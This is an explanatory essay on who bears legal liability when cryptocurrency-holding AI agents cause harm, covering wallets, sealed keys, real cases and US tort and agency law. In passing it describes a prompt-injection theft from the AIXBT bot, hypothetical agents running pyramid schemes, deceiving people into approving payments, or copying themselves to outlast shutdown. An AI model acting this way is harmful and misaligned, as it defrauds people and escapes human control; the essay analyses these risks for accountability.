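# Who answers for harm done by AI agents that control their own money

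## How an AI agent comes to control money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages and, increasingly, making payments. (The law uses "agent" differently, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf.) Many agents that buy things use the card or bank account of the person they work for. Some hold cryptocurrency instead and spend it without a person approving each payment. A few are set up so that nobody, including the person who started them, can take the money back.

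When such an agent cheats a customer or sends funds to the wrong place, people disagree about who should cover the loss. Some say the launcher should, meaning the person or firm that starts the agent and first funds it. Others say it should be the makers of the model, the agent software or the wallet software, or the people who govern the agent and profit from it. Others propose placing the agent within a company or giving it a legal status of its own. Each view depends on assumptions about who can move the money and who can switch the agent off, which are technical facts that vary between agents.

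### Keys, wallets and contracts

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is digital money that runs without a bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared ledger, the blockchain, and agree on which new payments to add. Each balance is held at an address, a string of characters with no name attached, with a matching private key, a secret number that authorizes payments from that address. Whoever can use the key controls the money. The network checks the signature that the key produces but not who or what used the key, so a payment from a program looks the same as a payment from a person.

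A wallet is the software or device that holds the key. Some people leave their keys with an exchange, which can then refuse a payment much as a bank can. People and agents that keep their own keys have no such middleman. Banks open accounts only for customers whose identity they have checked, so software cannot open an account. A wallet requires no proof of identity, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main reason agents that cover their own costs would rely on cryptocurrency.

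A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and can itself hold funds. It might, for example, release a payment once some condition is met. In most cases, not even its author can alter it afterwards (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold its value steady, usually at one US dollar, which makes it more practical than Bitcoin for everyday payments. The issuer can often freeze it. Meme coins are tokens with no business behind them, and their price depends on how much attention they get. Anyone can create one in minutes, and three of the four best-known cases of agents with money involve them.

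Connecting an agent to all this no longer takes much skill. Marino and Juels list a toolkit from the exchange Coinbase, frameworks that let users set up a trading agent with little code, and a payment standard called x402 that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins.

### Four arrangements, from most human control to least

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent proposes a payment and a person approves it. A wallet can enforce this by requiring two signatures, one from a key that only the person holds. Marino and Juels recommend such co-signing but warn that an agent might learn to deceive people into approving payments without checking them. Requiring approval also makes these agents much less attractive to traders, who want software that watches prices around the clock and acts faster than a person could.

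A looser arrangement lets the agent spend on its own within limits that its user has set. With the Trust Wallet Agent Kit, released in March 2026, agents carry out real transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules that the user defines. *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, notes a plausible risk of financial harm if the safeguards fail. A spending cap limits the size of a loss, but the agent can still make unwise payments under the cap.

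In other cases the agent holds the key and makes every payment itself, but the person who launched it can still switch it off or empty the wallet. Some people can do one without the other. Someone who runs the server but has no copy of the key can stop the agent, but the money will then be stuck in the wallet. Someone with a copy of the key can empty the wallet even if the agent runs on a machine they can't reach. Qu and colleagues describe a version in which an agent and its copies all draw on one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can cut off all of them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer loses both that control and the income.

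Humans have the least control over a sealed-key agent, whose private key stays in protected hardware where nobody can read it. The agent's program runs and generates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a computer chip. Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that no one, including the deployer, can extract the key, look inside the agent or sign in its place. The chip can also issue a certificate showing which program produced a given output, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Strangers can therefore check that the advertised program, and not a hidden person, controls the wallet. This appeals to people considering buying an agent's token or trading with it, because a launcher who cannot access the funds cannot steal them. Protected hardware has its own weaknesses, however, and Allen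 and colleagues attach "important provisos" to its guarantees.

### What has happened so far

The researcher Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on X in June 2024. On 9 July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that the account had posted. That October a meme coin called GOAT appeared, the bot endorsed it, and within days its total supply was worth $225 million, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). Horowitz and Andreessen, in *Truth Terminal* (2024), credit an anonymous developer with creating the coin. Ayrey said publicly that neither he nor the bot had created it, though a popular version of the story credited the AI.

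The bot was also less independent than its fame suggested. Protos reported that Ayrey modified its code and could shut it down at any time. In a post carried by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet and would move it to a trust or similar entity. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a less reliable retelling, reports that withdrawals require the consent of both Ayrey and a council, and values the wallet at about $37.5 million. In both accounts, people controlled the wallet. CryptoRank reported that Ayrey found after a review that he was legally responsible for the wallet, and set up a foundation to take it over. None of these accounts describes a theft or a mistaken payment. The people who stood to lose had bought GOAT at a high price, partly because a chatbot endorsed it, and their money went to whoever sold to them.

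In March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), then worth around $100,000. Marino and Juels class the episode as command injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a program. According to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an intruder gained unauthorized access to the bot's dashboard and entered prompts that triggered the transfer. The money came from AIXBT's own wallet, but the bot's operators controlled the keys, since they changed them afterwards.

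**Lobstar Wilde** is the case reported in the most detail, though accounts of it disagree most about the numbers. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a meme coin in the agent's name, LOBSTAR, and gave its wallet five percent of the supply. The agent began sending small sums to people who begged from it on X. On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million LOBSTAR tokens.

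In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash traces the error to a crash. A tool name longer than 200 characters had made the agent's running conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new session. The agent recovered its habits from old transcripts but not the fact that it already owned the gifted tokens. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all. An X user quoted by ForkLog (2026), a crypto news site, suggested a simpler error, misreading 52,439 tokens as 52.439 million. Pash's version carries more weight because he had the logs.

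The published sums measure different things. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* sets several of them side by side:

| Sum | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $250,000 | The agent's post of 22 February, in ForkLog | The agent's figure for what it had sent |
| About $441,000 | SolanaFloor | Market price of the tokens at the transfer |
| Roughly $450,000 | pashpashpash | The launcher's figure for the same tokens |
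| About $40,000 | SolanaFloor and ForkLog | What the recipient got by selling them |
| $440,000 | ForkLog | Value of the same tokens after the price recovered |
| Almost $550,000 | SolanaFloor | Value of the same tokens at a later price |

ForkLog's $440,000 figure uses a price from after the rebound, so the higher figures for the transfer itself may partly reflect that later price. The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes for only $40,000, and the sale was large enough to push the price down as it went through. A court calculating damages would have to choose among these figures, which differ by a factor of more than ten.

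The agent used the key on a system that Pash ran, inspected and restarted, so he could have stopped it at any time. He had paid nothing for the tokens. By his account, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the episode because the publicity brought in trading fees. If anyone lost money, it was people who sold LOBSTAR during the brief slump.

**Spore.fun**, launched in 2024, is the closest example in real use to a sealed-key agent. Its agents run on a blockchain secured by trusted execution environments, and the key sits in the hardware. They hold their own wallets and social media accounts, launch tokens to pay for the computing they use, and produce successor agents. Hu and Fangting report that some lines survived in the market and others died out, but give no sums. Any losses would have fallen on people who bought the tokens of failed agents, and those buyers would struggle to say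 who had broken a promise to them. Qu and colleagues count both Spore.fun and Truth Terminal as only partly independent, because most such agents have a single source of income, usually a meme coin, and a change in one platform's rules could end it.

### Whether a wallet makes an agent harder to control

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that giving them ordinary money does not. In their opening scenario, a user tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

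The first kind of harm, called Autonomy, arises because no bank can halt or reverse a payment, and a fraudulent scheme goes on defrauding people even after someone has shut down the agent that wrote it. The second, Anonymity, arises because addresses carry no names, so investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent and not a person is behind it. The third is Automaticity. A smart contract guarantees payment once the work is done, so an agent could hire accomplices who have no reason to trust it and no idea what it is. In each case the cause may be an error, a criminal user, or an agent whose goals differ from what its makers intended.

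Marino and Juels raise several objections to their own case. People must go through exchanges and other businesses to spend cryptocurrency on most things, and those businesses can identify customers. The ledger is public, which helps investigators. The Ethereum network has at least once rolled back its history to undo a theft. One could also argue that these are existing blockchain crimes, only committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents differ from human criminals because agents can work at a scale no human gang could match, they make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and they may seek money as a step towards other goals.

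Lobstar Wilde's transfer and the AIXBT theft, which Marino and Juels both cite as early evidence, support part of this argument. In both cases, no institution could reverse the crypto payment. But neither case shows an agent that nobody could trace or stop. The public knew from the first day who had launched Lobstar Wilde, and AIXBT's operators were changing keys soon after the theft.

Allen and colleagues argue in their survey that a wallet automates an agent's payments but does not make the agent autonomous. Promoters of "agentic wallets" say that it does, and that the agent can then earn, spend and survive alone. The survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script, and execution autonomy if outsiders cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It lets an agent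 make payments without human approval, which ordinary financial systems can also let software do. Whoever runs the model or the servers can still turn them off.

The two works are less opposed than they look. Juels is an author of both, and the survey lists unstoppable agents among the dangers that need research. They disagree mostly about how much to infer from an agent having a wallet, but the harder question is where the agent runs. If it runs on a server rented in its launcher's name, Allen and colleagues are right, and the launcher can shut it down. A sealed key alone does not change that, because whoever holds the machine containing the chip can cut the power. Cutting the power stops the agent but does not release the key, so neither the launcher nor the victim can reach the money.

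To outlast any one host, an agent would have to pay its own way and move. Qu and colleagues put this as two conditions. Expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The agent's costs here are, in order, running the model, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. It must also start new copies of itself faster than others take them down. In April 2026 they knew of no agent that had managed all this over a long period, but they judged it a near-term possibility because the parts already exist. Hu and Fangting imagine another route, in which the launcher dies or loses the keys, nothing on the blockchain records this, and the agent goes on trading. If it runs out of funds it freezes, but a stranger's deposit can restart it years later. Their work is speculative design built around a fictional standard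 dated 2035, not a forecast, but it starts from an everyday problem, an owner dying or losing a password.

### What a victim needs

Under US law, an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability, and courts cannot impose damages on software, according to a law firm's analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Responsibility therefore has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other party the law recognizes. A victim has to find a reachable party, meaning someone they can identify, hold legally responsible, and make pay or stop the conduct.

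A victim who sues over harm done by an AI agent must name a person, since a court cannot summon an address on a ledger. The victim also needs a legal ground for holding that person responsible for what the agent did, such as carelessness in setting it up or a duty that comes with owning the business. Finally, the person must have either assets that a court can reach or the power to stop the harm, or the judgment is worth little.

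Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. If Lobstar Wilde had sent away a customer's money, the customer could have learned within minutes that Pash had launched the agent and could halt it, but would still have had to show why Pash should pay for an unintentional software fault. The company hosting a sealed-key agent may be easy to find and able to cut the power, but may have done nothing wrong and have no way to open the wallet. That wallet may hold enough to repay everyone, and anyone can look up its balance.

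## The view that whoever launches or uses the agent answers

On this view, existing law already makes the person who set the software to work answerable for harm done by most AI agents. That person may be the launcher, or a customer who gives instructions to an agent that a company runs. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm FKKS expects courts to apply doctrines they already know, with agency law among the most important.

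### Software as an instrument

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a broker who buys shares for a client. The standard summary of US agency law is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which courts often follow though it does not bind them. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another person (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A program is not a person and cannot consent. Dalton Powell, writing on agency law and AI, notes that the Restatement treats programs as instrumentalities of whoever uses them. Desai and Riedl likewise call AI agents tools in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), because agency requires mutual assent.

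This view mostly helps victims. A client whose broker makes an unauthorized deal can sometimes disown it and leave the other side to sue the broker. But someone who uses a program instead has no second person to blame, so the program's acts count as the user's own.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis that recounts the case, found no example of such a defence succeeding. However, a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind American courts, and this one concerned statements on a company's own website, not payments.

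American legislatures have adopted much the same rule for contracts. Nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, and Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and the official comments to the uniform act describe such a program as its user's tool. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, which allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing, so whoever launches an agent cannot escape a bad trade by claiming not to have known about it.

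Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The act does not define when an action is attributable. Nobody will dispute attribution when a business runs its own purchasing agent, but it becomes the central issue when the person who launched a sealed-key agent walked away three years ago.

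Treating software as an instrument also removes a protection for the other side of a deal. Desai and Riedl explain that under ordinary agency law, a human agent who hides the existence of a principal is personally bound by the contract, so the other side can at least sue the agent. A trader who makes a deal with an anonymous AI-controlled wallet has nobody to sue until someone discovers who is behind the wallet.

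### Carelessness by the launcher

Many victims have no contract with anyone, so they need tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and usually its main branch, negligence. To recover from the agent's user, for example, the victims of the pyramid scheme in Marino and Juels's opening scenario would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and a loss that the law compensates.

**Duty.** California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Ayres and Balkin cite, states the general duty more narrowly, for conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. An agent with a wallet seldom creates such a risk, which is a serious obstacle to holding whoever launches or uses it liable under that duty.

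**Breach.** A common way to judge carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an agent handles $300,000 of other people's money and has a one percent chance each year of sending it all to the wrong address. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, which would clearly justify a spending cap that takes an hour to set up but not a full-time human monitor. Klungness and Rosenthal, in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, expect plaintiffs to argue that a company was careless in deploying the agent or in managing it afterwards.

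Lobstar Wilde shows why that second possibility matters. Few people would have predicted that an overly long tool name would crash the agent. But if the wallet had held customers' tokens, a jury could still find it careless to restart the agent without checking that it had an accurate record of the wallet's contents, or to let it give away everything in one transaction.

**Causation and foreseeability.** The victim must show that the loss would not have happened without the careless act, and that it was the kind of loss whose risk made the act careless. The launcher need not have foreseen the details. In the pyramid-scheme case, the question would be whether dishonest fundraising was a foreseeable result of telling software to make money by any means. A criminal's intervention does not always excuse the launcher. If customers had lost money in the AIXBT theft, and the operators had carelessly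 left the dashboard open to intruders, the operators could not have used the intruder's guilt as a defence.

### The comparison with an employer

Negligence law gives nothing to people harmed by an AI agent whose launcher was careful. Vicarious liability would cover them. Under this rule, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. Several scholars would treat whoever launches or uses an AI agent in a similar way.

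Ayres and Balkin start from the problem that many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended, while current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense. If liability required intention, people could avoid it by handing the work to software. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and judge the people who design and use it by objective standards such as reasonable care. They argue that the law sometimes considers a person's actual thoughts to protect human liberty and avoid deterring lawful speech and action, but a program has no liberty to protect. They also argue that people should not owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

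The proposal is persuasive on intention but less clear on who pays when the human was careful. A launcher might pick a well-tested model, cap its spending and check its logs, and the agent might still make a false claim that a reasonable human trader would not have made. The launcher pays if courts judge the agent's conduct and hold the launcher liable for it, as they would an employer, but not if they judge the launcher's own conduct. Ayres and Balkin write at one point that responsibility passes to whoever stands in the principal's position, and at another that objective standards for AI mean reasonable care by people. They also leave open whether the standard should be negligence, strict liability or a trustee's higher duty.

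Some people who launch or use an agent resemble employers more than others do. An employer answers for employees partly because it controls how they work, while a customer who hires an independent contractor usually does not answer for the contractor's wrongs. A trading firm that writes its own agent's instructions and watches it all day resembles an employer. Someone who asks a company's shopping agent to find a birthday present looks more like the contractor's customer.

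Others object that agency law controls people by means that do not work on software. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. Desai and Riedl add that a program does not fear a lawsuit. Both points count against treating the AI as an employee whom the law can discipline, but not against holding the launcher liable, since the launcher can fear a lawsuit and can decide how much money the agent gets.

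PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a related case against Workday, a maker of HR software. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. But Workday is a company that plaintiffs can sue, so the case does not establish that software with nobody behind it can be anyone's agent.

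Fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If an agent lies to sell a token and its launcher never knew, no human has committed fraud in the ordinary sense. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests factors for deciding when courts should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, their argument would let a court attribute such conduct to a developer, deployer or user without making the AI a legal person. Most victims would probably have claims against the same defendants under this approach as under Ayres and Balkin's, but Gervais and Nay would let a court call the lie intentional, while Ayres and Balkin would measure it against reasonable behaviour.

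### Purely financial loss

Even a clearly careless launcher may owe nothing to a stranger who loses money. Under what lawyers call the economic loss rule, people in most American states have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing financial loss to others who suffer no injury or property damage. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and a company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repair. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the dock did not owe the charterer for its losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled similarly against businesses that lost customers because residents had moved away from a leaking gas storage site nearby.

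The usual justification is that financial losses spread without a natural limit. Everyone who sold LOBSTAR during the slump after Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift could say that a careless restart had cost them money. If Pash owed them all damages, one software fault could produce thousands of claims, many from people who had been speculating on a joke token.

The rule has gaps, and a victim's chance of recovering their losses depends heavily on which gap applies. Customers who hand their savings to a company's trading agent have a contract with the company, and possibly the stronger claims that clients have against a financial adviser, though the contract may limit what they can recover. A person whose tokens the agent takes without permission can sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, and the taker's honest belief that they owned the property is no defence. Several courts have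 allowed such claims over cryptocurrency, but whoever launched the agent might still argue that no human intended to take anything. Someone who bought a token because of the agent's false statements has a weaker case, because a negligence claim will often fail and a fraud claim faces the difficulty that no human intended to deceive.

Limits on recovering purely financial losses weaken the launcher view more than its defenders usually admit. The standard examples of AI harm, such as a car crash or a wrong diagnosis, involve bodily injury, which the general duty of care covers well. Harms from an agent's control of money are mostly financial, so the victim generally needs a contract, a special relationship with the defendant, or a wrong other than carelessness. German law generally gives no damages for carelessly caused financial loss alone, while French law has no such general bar.

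### What California's AB 316 forbids

California has ruled out the excuse that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so it still covers an unusually independent agent. Someone who launched an agent and then walked away probably still "used" it.

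The law creates no new ground for suing anyone, and victims must still prove every element of their claim. Before it passed, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might read it as barring any evidence about an AI system. According to a later analysis published by the California Legislature, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the matter. A defendant may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

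A launcher therefore cannot argue in a California court that the agent, not the launcher, did the harm, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to act as it did. For an agent that has been running alone for years, that argument was always the stronger one, and it is still available. The change does help the victim of an ordinary payment error, because it removes a distracting defense. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a response to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. The economic loss rule does not block claims in such cases.

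### Payments that were authorized but wrong

Sometimes an agent harms its own user. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorized the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not what the user asked for.

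Consumer law offers users little protection from their own agents. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a purchase by an agent that the cardholder told to spend is hard to call unauthorized. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, but not mistakes made by their own program.

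A customer would be better off with a human travel agent. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The employer has to pay because the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered the cost. If the assistant sent the document to the wrong city, the employer might still have to pay the courier, but could then recover the money from the assistant. A user who has to pay for an AI agent's mistake cannot recover anything from the agent, and can only turn to the company that supplied it.

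ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, mostly avoids the problem by asking for the user's approval first, which gives the user a chance to notice mistakes such as flights for the wrong weekend. It lets OpenAI's "dots" agents pay merchants by card, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). A summary of the terms on a Korean developers' forum says that the user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen, and that any important change requires a new approval (PyTorchKR, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, 2026). Merchants handle refunds and card issuers handle disputes.

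That check may not last. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases over time, and Wagman thinks the company should allow it, since an agent that needs approval for everything only makes checkout faster. OpenAI's general terms already put much of the risk on users. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, reports that people who deploy dots must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor what the agents do, and are liable for transactions the agents make for them. Those terms apply between OpenAI and its customer, and cannot take away the claim of an outsider who never agreed to them.

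Users of Coinbase's agent tools have less recourse. When an agent pays a website in stablecoins through x402, no credit card is involved, so the user has no card issuer to dispute the payment with. ConductAtlas compared Coinbase, OpenAI, Visa and three other companies and concluded that liability for unwanted agent purchases is not clearly divided among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer. Unless the seller agrees to a refund, whoever launched or used the agent will normally bear the loss simply because the money is already gone.

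Wagman wants the industry to decide in advance who bears such losses, for example by charging whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip readers pay for certain kinds of fraud. But deciding whether the user's instruction was ambiguous or the model misread a clear one is much harder than checking whether a shop has a chip reader, and a rule that depends on that decision would cause the disputes it is supposed to prevent. Wagman also proposes a signed record of what the user wanted as well as how much the agent may spend. This would give the parties better evidence, and a specific instruction such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" would leave them little to dispute.

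### When the launcher is gone or could not have known

This view works best when somebody is still using the agent. The Restatement's comments, which Desai and Riedl quote in a footnote, presuppose that throughout the relationship a principal can assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end the relationship. A launcher who has sealed the key and kept no way to instruct the agent or shut it down can do none of these things. It is also a stretch to say that this launcher is still using a tool.

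Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that some AI agents are historically unusual because no identifiable human can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced on their account. The law has given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders in that position.

In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) argues that American law must attribute every action of an AI agent to a person or company, even when the AI behaves unpredictably. A court will look to that person or company, but it may not find anyone liable. If nobody was careless and no contract covers the harm, the loss stays with the victim, as it does after many accidents.

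The problem gets worse if the launcher dies. A victim can bring a claim against the estate, but the deadlines are short (in California, generally one year from the death), and the heirs may have spent the money long before the agent does any damage. In Hu and Fangting's scenario, a stranger's deposit activates an agent years after its launcher died. A court could reasonably treat the stranger as the new launcher if the stranger knew what the deposit would do, but the case for that would be weak if the stranger sent the money by mistake.

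The best reply to these cases is that the careless act took place at the launch. When the launcher seals the key and gives up every means of stopping the agent, they are alive, in full control and able to choose otherwise. This is careless even if they cannot foresee the specific error, because software left alone with money for years will predictably go wrong somehow, and nobody will then be able to stop it. The wrong would also be the launcher's own, so putting the agent into a company later would not erase it.

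Sealing the key does protect the public, as a launcher could argue, because it prevents the launcher from stealing the funds. But a launcher can provide that protection without making the agent unstoppable. The wallet could let several people pause payments but not withdraw money. It could also have a daily limit, or an expiry date after which the remaining funds go to a named recipient. These measures are a small burden compared with the possible loss, so under Hand's formula it is hard to excuse leaving them out.

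The victim would also have to show that a pause button would have helped, which is plausible for a scheme that defrauds people over months but not for a transfer that takes seconds. Buyers who chose the token because nobody could interfere with the agent may have accepted some of the risk. The economic loss rule applies to a careless launch as much as to careless supervision. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would remove the need to prove carelessness, but courts have developed it for things like blasting, which threaten physical harm.

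A court would also judge the launch by what a reasonable person knew at the time. Someone who released a sealed-key agent in 2024 could argue that hardly anyone had described the dangers. New launchers will find this argument much harder to make after Marino and Juels's warnings in 2025 and the publicity around Lobstar Wilde in 2026.

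## The view that those who build and supply the agent answer

The company that sells the model behind an agent usually has an office and revenue, whereas the person who launched the agent may be dead, broke or known only by a username. Makers can also often prevent harm more easily than anyone else. After Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift, Pash could fix the underlying fault for one agent, but whoever maintains the framework could fix it for every agent built on it. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model badly should bear a share.

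*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that makers will spend too little on protecting strangers from their agents unless they have to pay for the harm. A customer whose agent wastes money can switch to a competitor, which pushes makers to improve, but a stranger whom the agent defrauds has no such leverage.

However, a single agent may combine one firm's model, a framework maintained by volunteers and an exchange's wallet toolkit. The volunteers may have no money to pay for the harm. The model's maker has money but does not know whether the agent controls $50 or $5 million, whereas the launcher knows and can cap the amount. Who could have prevented the harm most easily therefore depends on the accident, and sometimes it will be the launcher.

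### Suing over a defective product

Under American product liability law, an injured person can sue a product's manufacturer and sellers without having a contract with them and, for some defects, without proving carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the thing is a product, that the defendant distributed it commercially, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law covers.

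Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California treated some platform features as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product and let the claims against its maker proceed. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

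A company that sells access to a trading agent clearly distributes it commercially. A programmer who posts agent code online with no business motive almost certainly does not, and neither does a company whose agent does damage while working for the company itself. Ramakrishnan warns against extending the rule to free releases, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution answers for its defects. A hobbyist who put someone else's free model into an app could then owe as much as the model's developer.

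Most complaints that software is defective concern its design. Under one test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than consumers expect. Under another, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A maker would struggle to defend wallet software that lets an agent send its whole balance in one payment without confirmation, since a default limit costs very little to add.

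A model is harder to judge this way because, as Ramakrishnan points out, developers discover much of its behaviour through training rather than designing it directly. If the developer's failure was to test too little, or to ignore how customers were using the model, asking jurors about "an alternative design" may only confuse them.

Many product liability claims over an agent's use of money will fail because the loss is purely financial. Product liability covers harm to people and property, and mostly leaves purely financial loss to contract law. A customer whose trading agent makes foolish purchases has suffered a financial loss. If the agent sends the customer's tokens to a stranger, the customer can argue that this is a loss of property. However, the tokens are undamaged and now in someone else's wallet, and the argument is largely untested.

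### Carelessness by the maker

Negligence law does not require a product or a sale, so it can apply to free releases, stolen models and a company's internal use of its own agents. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability as the main basis for claims against the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most AI agents now use. But a maker, like a launcher, has no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

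Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent decides on its own to defraud someone. The developer never tested for such behaviour. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should obviously pay, but the victim has no negligence claim under existing doctrine. Ramakrishnan compares the agent to an escaped parrot that belongs to a famous stock trader and chatters about the markets. Someone who buys shares because of what the parrot said cannot sue the trader, and current law treats the agent the same way as the parrot.

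Ramakrishnan would therefore have courts recognize a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A general duty to prevent fraud by others would go too far, since it could make a programming teacher liable if a student later used the lessons to steal.

Several arguments support singling out AI developers. Many have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, people who deal with an agent depend heavily on its developer's care, and the developer made the agent and its dispositions. The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim whose loss was purely financial sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee whose past behaviour should have alerted it. However, a bank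 supervises particular employees, while a model developer may have millions of customers and be unable to see what their agents are doing.

For agents with wallets, the duty would clearly cover the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine, because a person who ran it would be committing fraud. It might also cover sending a customer's tokens to a stranger, since that could be conversion. It would not cover a reckless but lawful trade. Ramakrishnan also suggests a broader version of the duty, based on the clear safety expectations of users and third parties, which might apply if a maker advertised an agent as protecting money and the agent gambled that money away.

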